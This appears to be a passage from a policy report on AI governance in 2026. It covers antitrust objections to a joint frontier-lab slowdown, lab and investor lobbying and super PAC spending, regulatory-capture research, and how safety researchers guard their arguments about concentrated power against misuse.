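Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Cohere competes with the labs he was criticising, but it could benefit if they slowed down. A company outside a cartel usually gains because it can offer customers what the members hold back, and slower progress at the leading labs would give Cohere time to catch up. Gomez's complaint makes more sense if the labs' agreement sets rules for everyone, and he said he feared that a few commercially aligned companies would write the rules while protected by a waiver.

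Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive who now advises companies on AI, also accused the labs of wanting "cartel-like policy". He predicted that they would protect themselves by telling people open models were no good. But he thought the moment called for coordinated safety work, which he described as a very hard problem.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but criticises his plan anyway. Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside a lab without legal powers. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator on a fifth of a colleague's pay would soon apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed. He thinks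 bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

This is a serious problem for a private agreement, because each lab would need reliable evidence that the others were keeping their promises. It is a weaker objection to the November plan, which would require evaluators by law, though Congress would still have to decide who paid them.

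Arnav Rao and Daniel Hanley, a co-author of the competition plan that Mozilla's foundation funded, reached a similar conclusion about the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026), they call the labs' request for it "a ruse". They argue that, until Washington has better leadership, labs can hold safety talks without an exemption if the talks are properly structured and publicly supervised. The labs' request had treated a need to talk about safety as a need for immunity.

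When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a politically varied group of antitrust experts about a joint slowdown, almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption from antitrust law. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common answer was to keep the law as it is and have the agencies explain how it applies. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not keep people safe.

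Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Just Security answers that agency opinions often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. That delay is a good reason for the agencies to approve rules for urgent warnings in advance, but a much weaker reason to exempt a slowdown that would last months or years.

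### Why a lab would not slow down alone

A lab that thinks AI is moving too fast could avoid the legal risk of an agreement by slowing down on its own. David Sacks made this argument on the night Amodei's essay appeared, telling the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that safety was the companies' responsibility. The title of Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes the same point as Sacks. He is right about the law if each lab acts independently, but his encouragement would not protect labs that acted together, because private customers can sue regardless of what an official or adviser has said.

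The labs reply that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the frontier advances anyway. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab that lost 14 days while its rivals kept going would face models able to do tasks about 9% longer than its own could. If it lost 60 to 90 days, the difference would be 46% to 77%. These figures overstate the effect of Amodei's speed limit, which would delay only the use of a new model in research. But they help to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants a law that makes everyone wait at least four times as long.

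The reply is plausible, but a price-fixer could say the same thing. In a hypothetical example with two labs, each earns $10 billion if both race. If both slow down, each earns $11 billion because they spend less on training. If only one slows down, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. Neither will slow down alone, though both would earn more if they slowed down together. Companies in an ordinary cartel face the same incentives when they agree to raise prices.

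The reply explains why a slowdown needs coordination, but it doesn't show that the public would benefit. The benefit depends on whether the danger is real and whether the labs would use the time to reduce it. Someone who accepts Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack has a strong reason to want a delay, but might still not want the companies that profit from the delay to decide how long it lasts.

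Anthropic has also shown that a lab can act without waiting for its competitors. It admitted evaluators and delayed a training run by six weeks. That delay is a real disadvantage in such a fast market, and it weakens the claim that the company only wants to restrain others.

### Who would gain power

There are at least three ways to arrange a joint slowdown, and they give power to different people.

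| Design | Who sets the pace | Who gains power | Who can stop abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The labs that join | The leading labs, over their customers and perhaps over outsiders | Courts hearing antitrust cases, and any lab that leaves |
| Supervised agreement | Labs negotiate and officials approve | The labs in the room and the officials who supervise them | Antitrust agencies and courts, unless an exemption removes them |
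| Statutory limit | Congress, with an agency to apply the law | The agency and anyone who can influence it | Courts, voters and later Congresses |

A private agreement concentrates power in the labs most directly. Their executives would learn one another's plans and decide together which models the public could use. If they agreed to delay only releases, they could keep training stronger models for their own use, and the gap between insiders and everyone else would grow. This is the situation Forethought's researchers fear most. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover what labs do internally, which is hardest for outsiders to check.

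A joint slowdown might also fail. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares the idea to the oil exporters' cartel and points out that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join. Meta and Moonshot could both keep going while the others waited.

Supervision could remove some of these dangers. Officials could attend the talks, limit the agenda to safety, publish the results and invite smaller companies. Inviting smaller companies matters because the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others already share information, has no start-ups among its members. But supervisors can favour companies too. A president who could approve or refuse an agreement could use that power to bargain with every lab in it. Supervisors might also not believe that AI is dangerous. Donald Trump, who called the safety warnings a "hoax" that September, evidently did not.

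A statutory limit would bind Meta and SpaceXAI whether or not they agreed, and no lab would need to discuss its plans with a competitor. Four days after Amodei's essay, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen.

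Giving officials the power to approve each new training run would make regulatory capture more tempting than a fixed 60-day wait would, because the wait leaves them little to decide once they know which models it covers. The wait is cruder, since it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, but officials would find it harder to use as a favour or a threat.

An American statute would not bind Chinese labs, and the proposed wait is nearly as long as the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models in early December. Unless China slowed down too, American labs would lose part of that lead, though not all of it, because they could still sell a new model and do research without its help during the wait. This is why Amodei's plan also calls for coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports.

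## What lobbying and election spending show

Congress would have to pass any legal limit on the pace of AI, and AI companies and investors spend heavily to influence Congress. Their spending is good evidence of what they want, but not of whether their arguments are right. If an investor in start-ups calculates that a law would cost each start-up $2 million a year, anyone can check the calculation. When an investor makes a claim without a calculation, readers must decide how far to trust it, so the investor's financial interest matters more.

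The conduct of large labs can also be evidence about whether strict rules would protect them from competition, because they know better than outsiders what a bill would cost them and their rivals. If the leading labs expected such protection, they should want strict rules, and their executives should not be paying to stop them.

### Who supported which bill

If the incumbent-protection argument is right, large labs should favour safety bills and small companies should oppose them, more strongly as the bills get stricter. If the bills instead mainly impose costs on the companies they cover, large labs should oppose them and exempt companies should not care much.

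The table compares public positions on four state measures, with a dash where a position is unclear or undocumented. The newest measure, in Massachusetts, would make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

| Company or group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Massachusetts proposal (2026) |
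|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Raised concerns about an early version, welcomed the signed law | Supports it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Welcomed the signed law | Opposes it |
| Google | Opposed it | — | — | Opposes it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called the signed law a positive step | Belongs to the AI Alliance, which campaigned against it | — |
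| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Warned that it could entrench the biggest companies | Its founders funded a campaign against the bill's co-author | — |
| Y Combinator, which funds new start-ups | Opposed it, along with many start-up founders | — | — | — |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the first three bills, and OpenAI and Meta were friendlier to the weaker laws that followed. The incumbent-protection argument implies the opposite pattern for large companies. Start-up investors' opposition is consistent with the argument, but it could also reflect their worries about open models and about thresholds that might later cover more companies.

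Anthropic and Elon Musk are the exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic and Musk's xAI were both trying to catch up with OpenAI, and SB 1047 would have covered them too, so their support for the bill is hard to explain as a market leader's wish to keep challengers out.

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill is easier to explain by self-interest. The bill would require three evaluations of the models themselves, whereas a law that Illinois passed in May requires one outside audit a year. OpenAI wrote to legislators in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). A former congressional staffer interviewed for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its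 competitors have to pay for the same work. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, so it might gain in this way. But its gain would come at the expense of OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford evaluators. Sacks made a different charge, that Anthropic uses fear to hold back start-ups. A sincere belief that frequent testing prevents disasters would explain Anthropic's support equally well.

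Companies' public positions also don't always match their lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the essay it was meant to put into law.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and universities, bought advertisements against New York's RAISE Act in the weeks before Governor Hochul signed it. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* estimates that the advertisements cost only $17,000 to $25,000 but may have reached more than two million people. Hochul signed a different version from the one the legislature had passed. The timing suggests that opponents had some influence, but it does not show that the advertisements caused the changes.

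### Who paid for the campaigns

The largest political fund in the dispute is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on AI-friendly candidates from both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules.

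The committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported, citing the committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. By the end of March 2026, the total had reached $75.5 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their contributions, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The four donors had provided 99% of that total.

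Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors, according to the Citation Needed tracker.

It is somewhat inconsistent for a campaign that depends on four donors to warn about power in too few hands. Who the donors are matters more for the argument that incumbents want regulation to keep out competitors. In 2023 Andreessen warned that the heads of leading labs would use regulation to build a cartel. Two years later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was giving as much as Andreessen to a committee that fights regulation. Brockman's donation was personal, so it does not prove what OpenAI wants as a company. But he probably would not have given $12.5 million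 to this committee if he expected strict rules to protect OpenAI from start-ups. He could still expect OpenAI to benefit from a weak national law that overrode stronger state laws.

Meta has concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states, and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars. By August 2026 super PACs on both sides of the dispute were putting money into state races, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. States have passed most of the safety laws, and their legislative campaigns are usually cheap. A company can therefore turn its wealth into political power there, because a sum that would hardly affect a US Senate race could dominate a state assembly race.

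Anthropic has funded the other side through Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, giving it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the first donation would support candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later corrected this, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence any federal, state or local election.

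The restriction does not keep Anthropic's money entirely separate from the campaigns, because a non-profit that uses a restricted gift to pay for policy work can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least $60 million of support for regulation therefore came from elsewhere.

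People at Anthropic have also given money without this restriction. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). In April, Anthropic formed a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates from both parties and takes up to $5,000 a year from each employee (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

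### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against him by February, when Public First Action's Democratic arm put in $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

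By the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million for him, a total of about $23 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

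Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected regulation. Public First lost after spending nearly twice as much as its opponents, and Leading the Future replaced one supporter of safety rules with another. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

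Leading the Future spent eight times the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act, and the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The spending therefore seems more likely to have been a warning to other legislators that a similar bill could end their careers than an effort to avoid the costs of one state law. Such a warning would be an exercise of political power in the ordinary sense, even if it failed in this case.

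After the primary, the AI committees became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis, Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. If it did, the public could not see who was receiving the money.

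The spending won few competitive races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a tally in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million on the elections. Most of the money spent on races it could have changed went to candidates who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

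These defeats make it harder to argue that a few rich donors can buy AI policy. But a committee that loses elections can still influence policy in ways the results don't measure, since a legislator who fears its spending may never introduce a bill.

### Preemption as a test of consistency

Leading the Future wants one national rulebook, which would move authority from the states to Congress. That demand fits poorly with a general fear of concentrated power. Zuckerberg argues that competing owners of AI systems check one another, and this reasoning applies at least as well to governments. If California passes a bad law, people can compare the results with those in Texas, but nobody can make that comparison under a single federal law.

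Supporters of preemption reasonably answer that a company selling one product nationwide may have to build it to the strictest state's standard, so Californian legislators can in effect make rules for people who cannot vote against them. Following several laws also costs more than following one. If each state's rules required $200,000 of legal work a year, a start-up operating in ten states would save $1.8 million a year under a single law that cost the same. But a start-up exempt from frontier safety laws would save nothing on those, so the cost argument mainly supports preempting broader AI laws.

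The 2025 moratorium is harder to defend as a way to disperse power, because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The House passed it in May, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). After the Senate removed it, the Trump administration turned to an executive order, and supporters sought an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included the amendment (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*).

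A person who feared only government power could consistently support a moratorium, since fewer officials could then interfere with AI. Someone who also feared large companies would want to know what else would restrain those companies. The argument about China does not resolve this concern, and it could justify helping the leading American labs even if that made the market more concentrated.

Anthropic does little better on this test. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, which Reuters described as opposing federal efforts to quash state AI rules. Anthropic's own draft bill from the same year would have displaced state frontier laws without clearly meeting the company's condition that the federal law be at least as strong.

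OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which would be another way to get uniform rules. This would concentrate less authority than preemption because each state could still change its law later. It would also suit OpenAI, because the shared standard would be the one with fewer evaluations.

### Mistral and Microsoft

In 2023 the French start-up Mistral argued for protecting small developers in Europe as it campaigned for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It presented itself as an open European alternative to the large American companies. One of its most effective advocates was its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently cited him as an example of the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry. As an official he was known as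 a critic of technology companies, but after co-founding Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral.

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, with a partial exemption for open models and heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began to offer Mistral's models through its cloud service. Mistral also released a flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had ended up helping a large American company.

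Governments that wanted lighter rules to create an independent competitor had no guarantee that Mistral would remain independent or keep its best models open. Anti-monopoly advocates could have predicted this difficulty, since Mistral needed a cloud company to reach customers. Legislators could deal with it by attaching conditions to an exemption. For example, the exemption could end if the company stopped publishing its weights or sold a stake to a dominant cloud provider. The partnership does not refute what Mistral had said about compliance costs, and it did not give Microsoft control, since Microsoft's €15 million investment was less than 1% of Mistral's recent valuation of about €2 billion.

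### Influence outside elections

Industry also influences policy in ways less visible than elections and public campaigns. To study these, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They defined regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good policy has not captured them. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

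| Channel of influence | What a company does | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials in meetings and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or works with researchers whose findings reach officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds facts about its models or selects favourable ones | 9 |
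| Status | Benefits from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shapes the coverage that officials read | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Most also thought that nobody had yet captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter when a training run cost a billion dollars, because the price already kept small companies out.

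These interviews are useful evidence against treating strict regulation as the usual sign of capture, but they have limits. The number of interviews that mention a channel shows how widely experts worry about it, not how much it changes policy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study lacks the view of the people who do the lobbying. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and the creation of Leading the Future. Only four experts considered donations important at the time. One of the experts did recall that many elected officials had understood Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

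Written comments on federal policy are easier to study because agencies publish them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments that federal agencies had received on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Business comments should have contained more evidence if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone are probably not how industry captures policy. However, they measured only the evidence in the comments, not whether officials acted on it or what companies said in private meetings.

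Companies can use safety work to influence regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares how companies describe their technical safeguards with what they ask of legislators. It uses the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and trying to change the law. For example, a company might train a model on computer-generated data to avoid privacy rules about real people. It might also promote its own safety tests to persuade officials that voluntary standards are enough.

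Open models are one of Yew and Judge's main examples. Google told European officials that the AI Act should not apply to open-source software, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law included an exemption. The AI Alliance asked for similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge point out that "open" has no settled meaning, so a company that publishes its model's weights but not its training data can try to claim an exemption designed for more transparent systems.

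Critics similarly say that labs present safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises about when a model needs stronger safeguards, but describe the same science as too immature for binding law. In 2024, Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that the field's "nascency" was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

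The two positions can be consistent. A test may be good enough for a company that uses it cautiously and can soon replace it, but too unreliable to write into law. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safeguards fail or that the companies are insincere. They rely mainly on public documents and earlier research, which show how companies used these arguments but not whether the arguments persuaded any legislators.

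Anthropic now wants the government to require tests that the company considered too immature to prescribe in 2024. Better science could explain the change. But Anthropic's leaked draft did not let officials set standards for evaluators, so the labs and the evaluators they hired would still have decided what counted as a good test.

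## How safety researchers keep their position distinct

Lobbyists can use a researcher's warning as easily as a company's safety test. Suppose a researcher publishes an essay arguing that a lab with a long lead over its rivals could help its chief executive seize power, and that the law should make such a lab admit auditors and record how its executives use its models. A columnist who admires the essay writes that the great danger of AI is centralisation. A lobbyist then quotes the column against a bill that would require the audits and records, arguing that the federal agency enforcing it would also centralise power.

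In this example, coalition risk can arise without anyone lying. The columnist doesn't say who would hold the power or what would restrain them, so "centralisation" can mean either a lab's monopoly or an agency's authority. The lobbyist can then use a warning about the lab to argue against the agency that would supervise it.

### How often this has happened

Few documented cases closely match the full sequence, and there is no well-known example of a company or trade association citing *AI-Enabled Coups* against a safety bill. Sacks used the shortened form of the argument when he called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". But by then he had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for ten months, and nothing suggests he took the idea from safety researchers.

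The nearest case is that of Nathan Labenz, whose podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, rebroadcast an interview with Tom Davidson about AI-enabled coups. In his introduction to the episode, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Labenz said Davidson put the chance of such a coup at roughly 10% over the next 30 years, up from perhaps 2% without AI. He recommended the interview as a "counterpoint" to worries about open models. He said he took those worries "super seriously too", but the conversation had convinced him to take concentrated power "just as or even more seriously".

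Labenz kept both worries, and he was not lobbying. He also listed Davidson's remedies, including transparency requirements for frontier developers. His remark is a better example of someone changing his mind for a good reason than of coalition risk. But he compared Davidson's argument with the case against open models, which the main text of the coup report does not discuss. A lobbyist who quoted only that comparison could make Davidson's work sound like an argument for publishing weights.

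The best-known complaint of this kind came from the other side. On 29 October 2023, according to DailyAI, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He said the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he considered control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome imaginable. LeCun was describing a coalition risk in which safety researchers help the big labs instead of the investors. But OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 the next year, so they did not use the researchers' arguments in the way he expected.

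Clear cases are rare, possibly because investors already have their own argument about concentration and don't need to borrow one. Another possible reason is that citing the coup report would invite legislators to read its remedies, many of which would bind the largest labs. But lobbyists make many of their arguments in private meetings, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the problem is small.

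### How much leverage the technology right has

A borrowed argument does more damage when the alliance borrowing it is stronger. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has written the most detailed analysis of the "tech right", the investors and officials around Sacks who gained influence in the second Trump administration. In *The Devil You Know*, published in October 2025, he argued that this group had given Trump expertise, business connections, ideas and money, but very few votes. Software engineers are a small group, and many live in California, which Republicans are not going to win. The tech right has no threat comparable to that of Christian conservatives, who can threaten to stay home on election day.

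Leicht therefore expected the tech right to win mainly on subjects that most voters ignored. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had frightened legislators with a few expensive victories, but they could give way at little political risk because hardly anyone outside the industry cared. He doubted that Leading the Future could repeat this with AI, since voters care about their jobs and children. The AI committees' defeats in the 2026 midterms support his prediction.

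He also explained why Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked the populists who dislike AI most. No Republican senator belonged to the AI safety movement, so attacking it carried no political risk within the party. Dismissing fears about unemployment or teenagers' mental health would have brought him into conflict with powerful Republicans.

If Leicht is right, the tech right has plenty of money and needs arguments that appeal to people outside it. A safety researcher's warning about concentrated power would be useful for that, although Leicht does not draw this conclusion.

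The researchers who most want to spread AI widely may also need the tech right's support. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht discussed Drago and Laine alongside other writers who hope to decentralise AI, and found their political base weak. AI companies expect to earn more from replacing workers than from assisting them. Many citizens might prefer a secure job or a government payment to constantly trying to keep up with AI, and governments rarely give up control willingly. With so few natural supporters, the movement has an obvious reason to accept help from investors who already campaign for wide distribution.

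Leicht did not want safety advocates to destroy the tech right. He expected populists with a poor understanding of AI to replace it, and feared that they would push dangerous development into secrecy. He also thought that a divided Republican party made it easier for outsiders to influence policy. He favoured a deal that combined federal preemption with safety rules for frontier models. Such a deal could have overridden the state laws, which were the country's only binding safety rules for those models.

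Leicht's prediction that populists would replace the tech right has not come true so far; the tech right lost ground to security officials first. By the summer of 2026, his *Locked Down* described control shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he traced part of this shift to banks that took their fears of AI-assisted hacking to the Treasury.

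### What the researchers do, and what it costs them

Safety researchers seldom say that they are protecting their arguments from misuse. Except where noted below, that purpose is an inference from what they write and do.

Forethought names the person who might seize power and the check that would stop them. For example, it pairs the danger of a chief executive planting secret loyalties with audits designed to find them, so a lobbyist would find it hard to use that passage against audits. But specific proposals are long and can offend the people who must adopt them. Forethought tries to win those people over by arguing that even powerful leaders should want protection, because none of them can be sure who would seize power.

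Other researchers support wider access to models without supporting the release of every model's weights. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, academic AI researchers Asawa and Gonzalez say they want to avoid choosing between a few powerful labs and open models without safety oversight. They propose public-interest institutions, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists, where trusted outsiders could examine the inner workings of frontier models under secure conditions. They compare this to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls a similar approach "selective openness".

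Somebody would have to decide which outsiders to trust with access. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that access is not impartial when the labs choose the researchers and can dismiss them. A new institution would solve that problem, but its directors would become the new gatekeepers. Researchers they turned away might reasonably conclude that only open weights would guarantee them access.

Leicht focuses on limiting the regulator. He thinks the US government will inevitably take more control of frontier AI, so he wants to divide that control among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. If independent evaluators are better at testing models than the National Security Agency, the agency can't claim that only it has the necessary expertise. Leicht is open to allying with the investors on this issue. He thinks people who want to speed up AI and people who worry about its safety should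 both distrust centralised power, and calls this common ground "the beginnings of a coalition".

Limits on officials make abuse harder, but they can also slow the response to a real emergency. The reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft showed how easily critics can come to see a limited power as unusable. Leicht also accepts that waiting might produce a better law, but he still wants Congress to act soon.

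Safety researchers can also distinguish themselves from companies that use similar language by publicly criticising safety-minded labs. In June 2026, *A Fable about the future of power*, published in Transformer, a newsletter that takes AI risk seriously, criticised Anthropic over Fable 5. Anthropic's staff were using Fable and the more powerful Mythos to automate much of their research, but the company stopped customers from using Fable for frontier AI development. It kept these restrictions even after it stopped hiding them. Transformer argued that Anthropic's motives should not matter, because the question was who ought to make such decisions. Konwinski made a similar point in July, writing that "good intentions are not a governance system".

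In December 2025 Leicht published *Anthropic Against Itself*, warning in the subtitle that the company could no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade all at once. Criticism like this makes it harder to dismiss safety advocates as Anthropic's allies. It might also weaken a company that can resist the government. After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons that were not ready, the department responded by designating it a "supply-chain risk". *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, describes labs' ability to bargain with the government as one of the main ways AI might turn out well. Someone who shares that view has a reason to criticise Anthropic less harshly.

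Safety groups have also formed alliances with organisations that distrust the whole industry. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined the consumer group Public Citizen in asking the Senate for government standards. Investors cannot easily present a consumer group as part of a plot to protect Anthropic. But safety groups that want anti-monopoly allies may have to spend some of their time and influence on AI's present harms. Fears of extinction have often overshadowed these harms, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

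Allies may also want the wrong law. Leicht told ChinaTalk that someone who fears unemployment might be satisfied if labs stopped selling AI agents and used their best models only internally. For a researcher who studies coups, this could be worse than doing nothing, because only a few executives would then have access to the most powerful AI. Leicht had published an essay in September 2025 called *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, with a subtitle about "summoning spirits it cannot control".

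The last option is to say less in public. *Locked Down* describes the early and middle stages of a government takeover of AI, but Leicht declines to describe the final stage because he doesn't want to help bring it about. Silence would also deny the investors material, though that isn't the reason he gives. He still names the laws that a president could use. Complete silence would make the law harder to improve, because legislators can't fix a weakness that nobody has described. It might also make safety researchers look secretive, when their critics already suspect them of seeking power.

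### A power to block a model's release

A hypothetical clause shows how these concerns differ. Suppose a bill said, "The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit the release of any frontier model that the Secretary finds to be a serious risk to national security."

American officials already exercise something like this power without such a law. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI, stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Fable 5, shortly after Anthropic had asked Congress for a legal power to block dangerous models. The department allowed the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, judged that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system. The Brennan Center,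 which works on civil liberties, pointed out that the executive order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the tests.

The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz expected officials to keep deciding case by case which models companies could release, to whom and when. The invented clause would give this practice a legal basis but would barely limit it.

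An investor would object to the delay and uncertainty, because the clause sets no deadline and a start-up with eight months of cash can't wait as long as Google can. An investor in open models would also worry about how the Secretary judged risk. According to Leicht, officials eventually accepted Fable because it had classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove such safeguards. Requiring them would therefore ban powerful open models in practice, even though the clause never mentions open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues more broadly that policymakers' fixation on safeguards has produced proposals that discourage open development.

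An anti-monopoly advocate would want to know who could use the model during the review. The June order provides for a government preview of up to 30 days, possibly followed by a period of access for "trusted partners". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a delay affects most businesses equally, so it changes competition little unless some of them get early access. A bank that received a powerful model a month before its rivals could fix its security flaws and develop new products first. The lab could also use the blocked model to compete with its customers.

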